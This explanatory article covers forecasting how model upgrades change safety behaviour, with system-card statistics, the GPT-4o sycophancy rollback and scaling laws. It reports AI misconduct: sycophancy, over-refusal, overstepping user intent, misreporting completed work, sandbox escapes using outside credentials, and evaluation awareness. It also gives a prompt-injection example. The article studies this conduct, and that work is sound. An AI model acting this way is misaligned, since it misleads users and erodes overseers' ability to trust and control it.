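# Forecasting how a model upgrade will change safety-relevant behaviour before release

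## What is a behaviour forecast for a model upgrade?

A behaviour forecast is a prediction, made before the outcome is known, of how often a new AI model will show a specific behaviour in ordinary use. For example, a forecaster might predict that after release, 8 in every 100,000 replies will contain violent content that the developer's policy forbids. Anyone with access to the later conversations can check the forecast by counting such replies.

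Forecasts are needed because developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, release new versions every few months. In an upgrade, a candidate model, which the developer is considering releasing, replaces the incumbent model, which people are already using. The developer usually wants the candidate to be better at something, such as mathematics or programming, but its safety-relevant behaviour can also change, for better or worse, even if nobody intended it to.

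Refusal, where the model declines a request, is the most familiar case. If a user asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix and the model declines to answer, that is an over-refusal, because the request is harmless. The opposite failure is producing disallowed content, meaning output that the developer's policy forbids.

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material that a model reads for a user, to divert the model from the user's task. For example, a user asks an assistant to summarise a hotel's web page, and the page contains an instruction, in type too faint for a person to notice, to praise the hotel and forward the user's calendar. An upgrade may make the model better or worse at ignoring such instructions.

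Confidence calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. When a model is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. A new model can give the right closing time for more museums than the old one and still overstate its confidence in those answers.

### Why an upgrade changes more than it was meant to

New training is the most obvious reason an upgrade changes behaviour. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers fine-tune it by showing it good answers, then having it write its own and reinforcing those that score well on reward signals such as correctness, safety and users' approval. The result depends on how they weight these signals, and the same parameters produce every kind of answer. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, compared fine-tuning to gene editing in Scientific American's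 *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, because a change meant to produce one outcome can have effects elsewhere.

Developers sometimes deliberately change when a model refuses. For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe-completions", a training method based on whether the model's output is safe rather than on a yes-or-no judgment of the user's intent. OpenAI found GPT-5 safer and more helpful than o3, an earlier model trained to refuse, especially on requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. The answer to such a request can therefore change after the upgrade even if the written policy stays the same.

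Behaviour can also change while the trained model stays the same. Increasing reasoning effort, the amount of working-out a model does before it replies, gives the model more room to weigh a doubtful request. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places ahead of each conversation, affects every reply. Safeguards around the model, such as filters that block certain outputs, change what users receive. In a post on measuring alignment, OpenAI acknowledges that these safeguards also limit what it can learn about how its models would act without them. A forecast for the model alone is therefore a different claim from a forecast for the finished product.

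### Scores, threshold judgements and forecasts

Developers publish safety results in a system card, which accompanies a model's release. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for GPT-5.2, has separate sections on topics including disallowed content, prompt injection, hallucinations and deception. Cards like this contain similar-looking statements that mean different things.

A test score describes performance on a fixed set of prompts. In the card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, OpenAI reports 0.967 on a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. The score is the share of replies without disallowed content, and the previous model scored the same. Later use can't contradict the score, because it counts only replies the model gave during the test.

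A threshold judgement places a model in a category that carries consequences. In the same card, OpenAI treats the model as "High capability" in biology, which brings a suite of safeguards, but judges that it does not reach High in AI self-improvement. New tests or a serious misuse could show that such a judgement is mistaken. Counting ordinary conversations would not reveal the mistake, because the concern is what a rare, determined person might achieve with the model's help.

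Only a forecast predicts how often a behaviour will occur in ordinary use, so only a forecast can be proved wrong by measuring that rate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports such forecasts, made at OpenAI for GPT-5.4. It presents them beside results on "challenging prompts", test prompts that OpenAI chose because earlier models had answered them badly. Four of the categories show how far the two measures can diverge.

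| Disallowed content | Failures on challenging prompts, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | Forecast for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies | Observed in use, per 100,000 replies, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.0% → 0.0% | 1.3 | 0.8 → 4.6 |
| Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 25.1 | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 15.9 | 24.9 → 15.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 7.7% → 0.0% | 12.0 | 13.2 → 11.4 |

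On extremism, neither model had any failures in the test, but the observed rate rose more than fivefold. The forecast correctly predicted an increase but was too low by a factor of about 3.5. On violent wrongdoing, the test result got slightly worse, but behaviour in use improved. The test result on non-violent wrongdoing was perfect. Taken as a prediction, it would have meant no such replies in use, but there were about 11 in 100,000.

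The tests are still useful, although OpenAI warns in the GPT-5.4 card that error rates on these prompts do not represent average production traffic, meaning the real conversations and tasks a deployed model handles. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) keeps targeted tests for rare but severe risks, and limits its own forecasting experiments to behaviours that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. Scores can also help show which of two models is safer, even when they don't show how often either will fail. In the study that OpenAI cites in its alignment post, models that scored better on a test tended to do better in production too, although some of them heeded warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases.

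### The 2023 dispute over ChatGPT

Researchers outside the companies began by measuring changes after release. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models then behind ChatGPT. One set contained 100 sensitive questions that a model should not answer directly, and the researchers labelled every reply by hand. GPT-4 answered 21% of the questions in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%. When the researchers put the questions inside a popular jailbreak prompt, GPT-4's answer rate fell from 78% to 31% between March and June, and GPT-3.5's fell only from 100% to 96%.

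GPT-4's response rate on 1,506 questions from public opinion polls also fell, from 97.6% in March to 22.1% in June. GPT-3.5 kept answering, but 27% of its opinions changed between versions. Chance explains only part of that change, because when the researchers ran each version twice, only 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's answers differed between runs.

Public argument focused on a different result. Scientific American reported that, in the first version of the paper, GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June. Many people read this as proof that the model had got worse. A commentary, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored perfectly. It also tested 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime"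 and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". It concluded that neither version could do the task, and that the model's behaviour had flipped without a decline in its capability.

Chen and colleagues then revised the paper to use 500 primes and 500 composites, and accuracy still fell, from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version. The critics had removed every number with a factor below 30, but the revised paper sampled from all composites in its range, many of which can be recognised by their last digit, so some of the March version's 84% may come from easy cases. The June version labelled 98.7% of the numbers composite, which fits the critics' explanation that the model's default answer had changed.

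The objection applies much less to the safety results, because refusing is itself a behaviour. If a model answered a medical question last month and declines it today, it has changed in a way that matters to the user, even if it is still capable of answering. The commentary acknowledges that a change in behaviour and a loss of capability can feel much the same from the outside.

Later work has found changes in behaviour even when the model's name stayed the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The provider can point that name at updated versions. Between the two tests, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. Studies of this kind can detect a change only after it has reached users.

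### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A developer can miss a change in behaviour even when it has access to the candidate model before release. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. On 28 April, it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval, typically through answers that flatter or agree with the user.

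OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts, describes a model that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

Before release, offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. People also seemed to like the candidate model in an A/B test, which gives the candidate to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. None of the pre-launch evaluations tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

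Some expert testers who tried the model by hand reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the positive figures and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong. By Sunday 27 April, early use had made the problem clear. The company changed the system prompt that night to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

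In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Days later, on 2 May, it gave a more detailed "early assessment" that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to make the model sycophantic. One of them was a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Both accounts are the company's own, and neither gives a rate of sycophantic replies before or after the update.

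The A/B test came close to a forecast because real users were talking to the candidate model, but it measured their approval, which flattery raises, rather than the rate of sycophantic replies. If OpenAI had labelled replies for sycophancy in both arms of the test, it would probably have seen the increase. The company later committed to adding sycophancy to its pre-launch evaluations and to letting behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good.

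### Scoring developers on their predictions

In April 2024, a year before the GPT-4o episode, Alan Chan proposed a test he called a prediction evaluation, which checks whether developers understand their models well enough to foresee how the models will behave. His essay, *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, appeared on the blog of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation.

His main example is a regulator who must decide whether to license a model. The developer submits the model with its test results. The regulator builds further tests of the same general kind but with more varied inputs, and describes them to the developer but prevents it from running them. The developer predicts whether the model will succeed on each test, and the regulator compares the predictions with the results. A developer that does little better than chance, about 50% on yes-or-no questions, has shown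 that it doesn't understand well how its findings carry over to new situations. The regulator might then ask for more testing, require closer monitoring or block release.

Chan notes that underestimating a model's dangerous capabilities may do more harm than overestimating them, which is a reason to score underestimates more harshly. But that would give developers an incentive to exaggerate. He suggests also grading the reasoning behind a prediction, or penalising developers who consistently overestimate. He proposes comparing developers' predictions with those of a control group who know only basic facts about the model, such as its size and the computing power used in training. He also doubts whether forecasting is always worthwhile, because a developer could simply run more tests and people may turn out to be uniformly bad at predicting the results.

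An undated forum post, *Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?*, suggests that developers might have to pass a prediction test at regular checkpoints during training before continuing.

In Chan's scheme, the developer predicts the results of other tests, and success at this is indirect evidence about behaviour in the outside world. He distinguishes the conditions a model will meet in use from its behaviour under those conditions, and addresses the latter. Records of real conversations help predict the conditions. In December 2025, Marcus Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll published *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations* on OpenAI's alignment research blog. The post aims to avoid evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and to anticipate misbehaviour using production data.

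All three also co-wrote the 2026 paper on GPT-5.4, which cites Chan and describes evaluation as "a checkable forecast". Williams and colleagues made their predictions by deployment simulation, in which the candidate answers messages from the incumbent's past conversations. They registered predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they improved the method, and they registered revised predictions on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They checked the predictions against ordinary use instead of Chan's second set of tests, and they had no independent judge like his. OpenAI's own researchers chose the categories, made the predictions and scored them.

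## What should the forecast contain?

People can disagree about whether a vague forecast came true. Suppose a developer predicts that a new model will produce "slightly less harassment". If harassment then falls in casual chat but rises in role-play, critics and defenders can both claim to be right. A forecast that outsiders can check needs nine items.

### The nine items

1. The exact model, its effort level and system prompt, and whether safeguards are on. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time, overstepped users' intentions in coding work more often than GPT-5.5 had. It suspects that Sol's persistence at the highest effort levels was partly responsible, and it saw stronger effects with system prompts that urged persistence. Yet for its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest effort settings, because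 most use happens there. Safeguards can even change which model replies. When Anthropic's filters block a cybersecurity request to Claude Fable 5.2, an older model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

2. The traffic and the period that the forecast covers. For ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI predicted that Sol would misrepresent what work it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. For coding tasks inside the company, it predicted more serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Nobody could fairly score one of these forecasts on the other's traffic. Dates matter because people's requests change, for instance when a school term starts.

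3. A definition of each behaviour, and the grader that will label it. In its table of challenging prompts for GPT-5.6, OpenAI merges harassment into hate, but its forecast gives harassment a rate of its own. Anyone who counted by the merged definition would get a different total. Graders, which are models with fixed instructions for labelling replies, also make mistakes. OpenAI warns that its grader for fabricated facts has lower precision than others, so more of the replies it flags are false alarms.

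4. The predicted rate and the change from the incumbent. A 40% rise means little until the reader knows whether it starts from one reply in ten or one in two thousand. Developers often publish only part of this. In its card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI wrote that one version "generally refuses fewer requests for mature content", without a rate. The safety table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* has the opposite gap. It shows a change of −0.08% in unjustified refusals from Gemini 3 Pro, but neither model's rate.

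5. Uncertainty. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of harmless test requests, against 0.05% for Opus 4. The margins of error were 0.09 and 0.07 percentage points, so the apparent increase could easily be chance. A forecast needs a range too, with a stated probability that the outcome will fall inside it.

6. A baseline. The simplest is the previous-rate baseline, which assumes that the candidate will show a behaviour exactly as often as the incumbent did. A forecast that does no better than this adds nothing. The developer should also fix the comparison model in advance. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews system cards, complains in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google compared its new model with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, choosing whichever made the new model look better.

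7. Whatever the forecast leaves out. A developer that samples only text conversations learns nothing about replies to photographs, and people who withhold their data may ask for different things from people who share it. Without a list of such gaps, readers will apply the rates to uses that nobody examined.

8. The rate that would delay release or trigger a fix. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain's statement described the bar in words only, so outsiders can't tell how far short the model fell. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI explains that a model must now pass a safety review before each new stage of use. If reviewers choose the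 limit after they have seen the forecast, they can choose one that the model passes.

9. The date on which the developer froze the forecast, and the scoring rule. Cards change after publication. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised its health scores on 22 September, after finding that it had misconfigured the tests. Corrections improve a test report, but a forecaster who can revise a prediction after seeing the outcome can never be wrong. The same goes for a scoring rule that the forecaster picks afterwards.

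### OpenAI's forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol

Section 3.1.2 of the GPT-5.6 card, dated 9 July 2026, is a forecast of disallowed content in ChatGPT. OpenAI made the forecast by deployment simulation, in which Sol wrote new final replies to past GPT-5.5 conversations.

OpenAI estimates that about 8.6 in every 100,000 of Sol's turns would violate its harassment policy. On average across the categories, it expects about as many violations as with GPT-5.5. Two changes stand out. Disallowed sexual content rises by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed mental-health responses fall by roughly 40%, from 0.03% to 0.02%. (The rounded rates give a fall of only a third, so OpenAI presumably calculated the 40% before rounding.)

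OpenAI's challenging prompts did not reveal the rise in sexual content. Sol scored 0.948 on them and GPT-5.5 scored 0.944 (higher is better).

| Item | Does section 3.1.2 state it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Model, settings, safeguards | Partly. It names Sol and gives rates for "model-level outputs", but no effort level or system prompt. |
| 2. Traffic and period | Partly. The prefixes come from ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5. There are no dates. |
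| 3. Definitions and grader | Partly. The categories follow OpenAI's policies, but the grader has no name or published instructions here. |
| 4. Rate and change | Yes. |
| 5. Uncertainty | Partly. There is a significance test and a typical simulation error, but no stated range around a predicted rate. |
| 6. Baseline | Partly. GPT-5.5's simulated rates are there for comparison, but not as a rival forecast. |
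| 7. Exclusions | Yes. OpenAI leaves out Terra and Luna, conversations with images or other media, and users who don't share their data. |
| 8. Rate that triggers action | No. |
| 9. Freeze date and scoring rule | Partly. The card has a date, but the forecast has no scoring rule of its own. |

The paper by Williams and colleagues, which OpenAI cites, contains some of the missing detail on method, but the missing action limit is a bigger gap. OpenAI calls the relative increase in sexual content notable, but concludes that the rate remains low and that Sol "meets our safety bar in this area". Without a stated limit, a reader can't tell whether a rate of 0.1% would also have met that bar.

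The forecast also excludes Terra and Luna, the two cheaper models in the same release. On challenging prompts about gore, Sol scored 0.708, Terra 0.600 and Luna 0.585. Sol's forecast is a poor guide to the other two when the differences are this large. The forecast describes Sol without its safeguards, so users should receive fewer violations than it predicts.

OpenAI published estimates for GPT-5.5 in that model's card but never scored them. By July it had changed its simulation so much that it considered a fair comparison infeasible, and it promised to prioritise such checks in future cards. It could have made the comparison if it had kept the old graders and sampling method running alongside the new ones. Freezing a forecast therefore includes preserving the graders and sampling method needed to score it.

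### How many of the changes could be false alarms?

OpenAI used a two-sided Fisher exact test to decide which changes to single out. The test compares the numbers of violating and acceptable replies in the two simulations. Its p-value is the probability that chance alone would divide the same total number of violations between the models at least as unevenly as in the data, if both models had the same true violation rate. The test is two-sided because it counts uneven splits in either direction. OpenAI treated a change as significant when the p-value was below 0.1.

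Suppose each simulation had produced 100,000 replies, with 50 sexual-content violations from GPT-5.5 and 70 from Sol. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, so the increase would count as significant. With 50,000 replies each, and 25 and 35 violations, the probability would be about 25%, and the same 40% increase would not count. Whether an increase counts as significant therefore depends heavily on the sample size, which OpenAI doesn't give in the text of the section.

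At a threshold of 0.1, each category that hasn't changed has up to a 10% chance of a false alarm. For *k* such categories, the expected number of false alarms is up to 0.1*k*, and the chance of at least one is up to 1 − 0.9^*k* if the categories are independent. OpenAI's table of challenging prompts has eight categories, and the forecast also covers harassment and mental health separately, so ten is a reasonable guess for *k*. That gives up to one expected false alarm and up to a 65% chance of at least one. OpenAI found two significant changes, so one of them may well be noise.

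OpenAI acknowledges that it did not correct for multiple comparisons. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. With ten categories, this would lower the threshold to 0.01 and limit the chance of any false alarm to at most 10%, but OpenAI would also miss more real increases. Leaving out the correction is defensible for a safety check, because overlooking a real increase usually does more harm than investigating a false alarm, but readers still need to know the number of categories.

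The test has a different weakness when violations are very rare. If two simulations of equal size produced four violations between them, even a split of four to none would have a p-value of 0.125. OpenAI could not have flagged that category, so "no significant change" would be almost no evidence about whether the model had changed.

Sampling is also not the only source of error. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's real traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2, and the larger errors were mostly in the rarer categories. If the predicted harassment rate of 8.6 per 100,000 were off by a factor of 1.2, the true rate could be as low as 7.2 or as high as 10.3. OpenAI calculates its predicted changes by comparing one simulation with another, which should cancel errors that affect both models equally. Those errors don't cancel in a predicted level such as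 the 8.6, so the predicted changes deserve more trust than the predicted levels.

### A specimen forecast

A forecast with all nine items can be short. The example below takes its rates for Sol and its exclusions from the card. Everything in italics is invented to fill the gaps.

> The developer froze this forecast on *6 July 2026*. It concerns GPT-5.6 Sol at *medium effort*, with *the ChatGPT system prompt of 1 July*, and counts the model's replies before any filter acts. It covers ChatGPT conversations from *13 July to 9 August 2026* among users who share their data. It excludes conversations with images or other media, *use through other companies' apps*, and the Terra and Luna models. *Grader version 4, whose instructions are attached,* will label *one million* randomly chosen replies.

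| Violations per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.5 (baseline) | Forecast for Sol | 80% range | Action limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | *8.5* | 8.6 | *5–15* | *20* |
| Sexual content | 50 | 70 | *45–110* | *120* |
| Mental health | 30 | 20 | *12–33* | *40* |

> *If any forecast exceeds its action limit, the developer will delay release. If any observed rate exceeds it, the developer will start work on a fix within a week.* *The score for each forecast is the larger of predicted/observed and observed/predicted. The developer will publish it beside the score of the baseline, which assumes no change from GPT-5.5.*

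The "no change" baseline makes this a demanding test. If the observed rate of sexual content were 55 violations per 100,000, the forecast of 70 would be right about the direction but would score worse than the baseline, because 55 is closer to 50 than to 70. The specimen also commits the developer to a published rule, under which it could still release Sol at a rate of 70 but could not later call 130 acceptable.

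### Which of the newest cards predict anything?

In the safe completions section of the card for its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports tests of challenging prompts, protections for users under 18, and the model's actions as an agent, but doesn't forecast disallowed content in use. OpenAI did run a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol. That comparison could become a forecast if OpenAI added a rate and said which later traffic it expected that rate to match.

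GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November 2026, according to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's summary of their card, which compares them with GPT-6 Astra mostly in words. Both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI also found that both were less resistant to jailbreaks, so it adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. A forecast would be especially useful after such a change, because users would want to know how many harmless requests the models will now refuse.

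Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.2 come closer to rates in actual use. Help Net Security reports that, in early testing across three of its products, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocked requests than with Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. These figures describe the safeguards around the model, and Anthropic presents them as test results, not as predictions for a later period.

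Its figures on escapes from a sandbox, a closed-off test environment, are further from ordinary use. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and the model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2, which is the same model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 21% for Mythos 5.1. The drop since Mythos 5.1 is large, but 3.1% is not an estimate of the escape rate in ordinary work, where tasks rarely require an escape.

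Anthropic warns against reading test results as predictions. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than any other recent Claude model did, and the company acknowledges that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict.

Anthropic's cards for other recent models also compare test results. Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in a set of cybersecurity tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 performed comparably to Opus 4.8 in evaluations of its usage policy, with over-refusal among the lowest of any recent model. These results show the direction of change for both kinds of error, which many cards do not, but they only describe sets of test prompts.

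In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz describes two other parts of Anthropic's approach that resemble forecasting. One is the update on alignment risk, which lists changes to the argument Anthropic made for the previous model. Mowshowitz likes the format but worries that Anthropic could dismiss each small change in turn and keep an argument that no longer holds. The other is a threshold in the company's safety policy for how much AI is speeding up its research. To meet it, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a specified acceleration. In a filing for its planned share sale, the company said it had met the threshold because of what it expects from future models. This prediction has consequences, but it concerns the pace of research, not how often a model will misbehave.

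Google published a 14-page model card for Gemini 4 Argon and a separate 217-page report, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which includes threshold judgements on biological and cyber risks, outside testing, and a discussion of evaluation awareness. Mowshowitz sums up the model card's scores on safety, tone and refusals as "number is better". He also quotes Google's statement that its red-team results, which come from people and programs trying to provoke bad behaviour, "satisfied required launch thresholds". So Google does set limits before launch, but the statement doesn't specify them.

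Among the results described here, only those in the GPT-5.6 card predict how often a released model will show a named behaviour in ordinary use.

### What the law requires when a model changes

Developers already document quite small updates. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists an addendum to the GPT-6 Luna card for a single update of 29 October 2026. Three sets of rules affect what such documents must contain, and none requires a prediction of how often a behaviour will occur.

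The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most advanced models, signatories send the AI Office a report explaining why they consider the model's systemic risks acceptable. Systemic risks are large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons. Signatories must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, such as further training, they must finish reassessing the risks before releasing the changed version.

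The same report must describe how the developer intends the model to behave, including its system prompt and the topics it should refuse. That covers part of the first item on the list of nine, but the developer can comply without estimating how often the model will depart from this intended behaviour. The Code does require signatories to estimate the probability and severity of systemic harm, in numbers or words, and to estimate when they will develop models that reach higher tiers of risk.

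California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers new frontier models and any "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Before or at release, the developer must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, with facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A doubling of over-refusals after an upgrade would fall far below that threshold, so this law would not require the developer to report or predict it.

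New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it in 2026 to follow California's law closely, and both laws focus on transparency about catastrophic risks.

### A comparison with medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a procedure that is closer to a forecast. The maker of a medical device normally needs the FDA's permission before significantly changing the device's software. Under a predetermined change control plan, the maker describes future changes and the FDA reviews them together with the device. The maker can then carry out those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

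In its December 2024 final guidance for AI-enabled software, the FDA recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain and test the software, and deliver the update, and includes the performance criteria the new version must meet. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change compared with the unmodified device, and how the changes might affect one another.

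The maker of a program that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from more types of scanner, and commit in advance to a minimum share of strokes that the new version must detect. If the retrained program falls short, the maker can't release it under the plan. A numerical limit like this, fixed before anyone sees the result, is the item most clearly missing from OpenAI's forecast. An outside body also reviews the maker's limit, whereas OpenAI judges Sol against its own unpublished standard.

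A performance criterion is different from a forecast. A maker who promises that the program will detect at least, say, 90% of strokes keeps that promise whether the true figure is 91% or 99%. The maker doesn't have to predict which, so meeting the criterion is only weak evidence that they understand their own software.

The procedure would also be hard to apply to a chatbot. The FDA advises makers to include only a limited number of specific changes that they can test. This suits a program with one medical purpose better than a general-purpose model, where retraining has side effects.

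## What can be predicted before the new model is finished?

A developer could set limits and prepare safeguards earlier if it knew before training ended what the candidate would be like. Some evidence comes from smaller models built by the same recipe, from earlier releases, and from partly trained versions of the candidate. This evidence is a much better guide to capability, meaning what a model can do, than to how often the model will misbehave.

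### Extrapolating from smaller training runs

Training a large model is expensive, so developers first train small ones and extrapolate. The loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, is the quantity they extrapolate most reliably. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). The loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.

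A scaling law relates this loss to *C*, the amount of computation used in training. The usual form is a power law plus a constant:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

The exponent *b* is negative, so the first term shrinks as computation grows. The constant *c* is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers fit *a*, *b* and *c* to the losses of several small models and then calculate the loss of a larger one. For example, if *b* were −0.05, using 10,000 times as much computation would shrink the first term by 37%.

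The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecast of a model's final loss. OpenAI fitted a curve to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results, and the final loss was very close to the prediction.

OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. The average of −log(pass rate) followed a power law (the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem). OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training finished. Most were accurate, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. The method requires small models that succeed at least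 occasionally, and forecasting rare failures poses the same difficulty.

Some abilities didn't follow such a curve. In a task called hindsight neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was wise when, by chance, a good bet lost or a bad one won. Earlier models had done worse at this as they got larger, so extrapolation would have predicted a poor result for GPT-4, but it answered almost perfectly.

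OpenAI still relies on loss. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which calls loss log-perplexity. On OpenAI's internal code, the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began solving open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the probability that a model typically gave to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 40% and then 47%.

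Pachocki acknowledges that it was not clear beforehand which capabilities would appear at which loss. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. A developer can therefore forecast a model's loss quite well without knowing what it will mean for users.

Loss also misses much of what changes in an upgrade. OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, and from the shift to models that reason before answering. Developers also teach a model what to refuse during post-training, so loss alone is of little use for forecasting refusals. Comparing loss across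 developers is harder still, because each uses its own test data. Microsoft's AI chief raised this objection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

### Predicting success on a task from other models' scores

People outside the large developers can rarely afford to train a series of models. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used about 100 existing public models instead.

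They began with each model's scores on standard benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a few combined scores can replace a long list. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, finds the weighted sums that preserve the most variation between models. One such sum accounted for about 80% of the variation and roughly measured general capability. Two more, which put greater weight on reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

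Within a family of models, such as successive sizes of Llama, these capability scores rose in a straight line with the logarithm of training computation. Some families got more capability from the same computation than others. The researchers then related the capability scores, *S*, to the success rate on a new task, *E*:

*E* = *h* · σ(*β*·*S* + *α*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^−*x*)

Here *h* is the highest possible success rate, and *α* and *β* describe how hard the task is and which capabilities matter for it. σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. With *h* at 100%, raising *x* from −4 to −2 lifts the success rate from 2% to 12%, and raising it from −2 to 0 lifts the rate to 50%. An ability can therefore seem to appear suddenly even though the underlying capability has been rising steadily. The researchers fitted the curve to weaker models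 and used it to predict how well stronger ones, including GPT-4, would do as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps.

Tests of such methods in 2025 had mixed results. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods on 38 past models. It then used a two-step method to predict that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, by the start of 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the time, had reached 80.9% in November 2025. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published data and found that performance on particular tasks scaled predictably in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experimental set-up could completely change the pattern.

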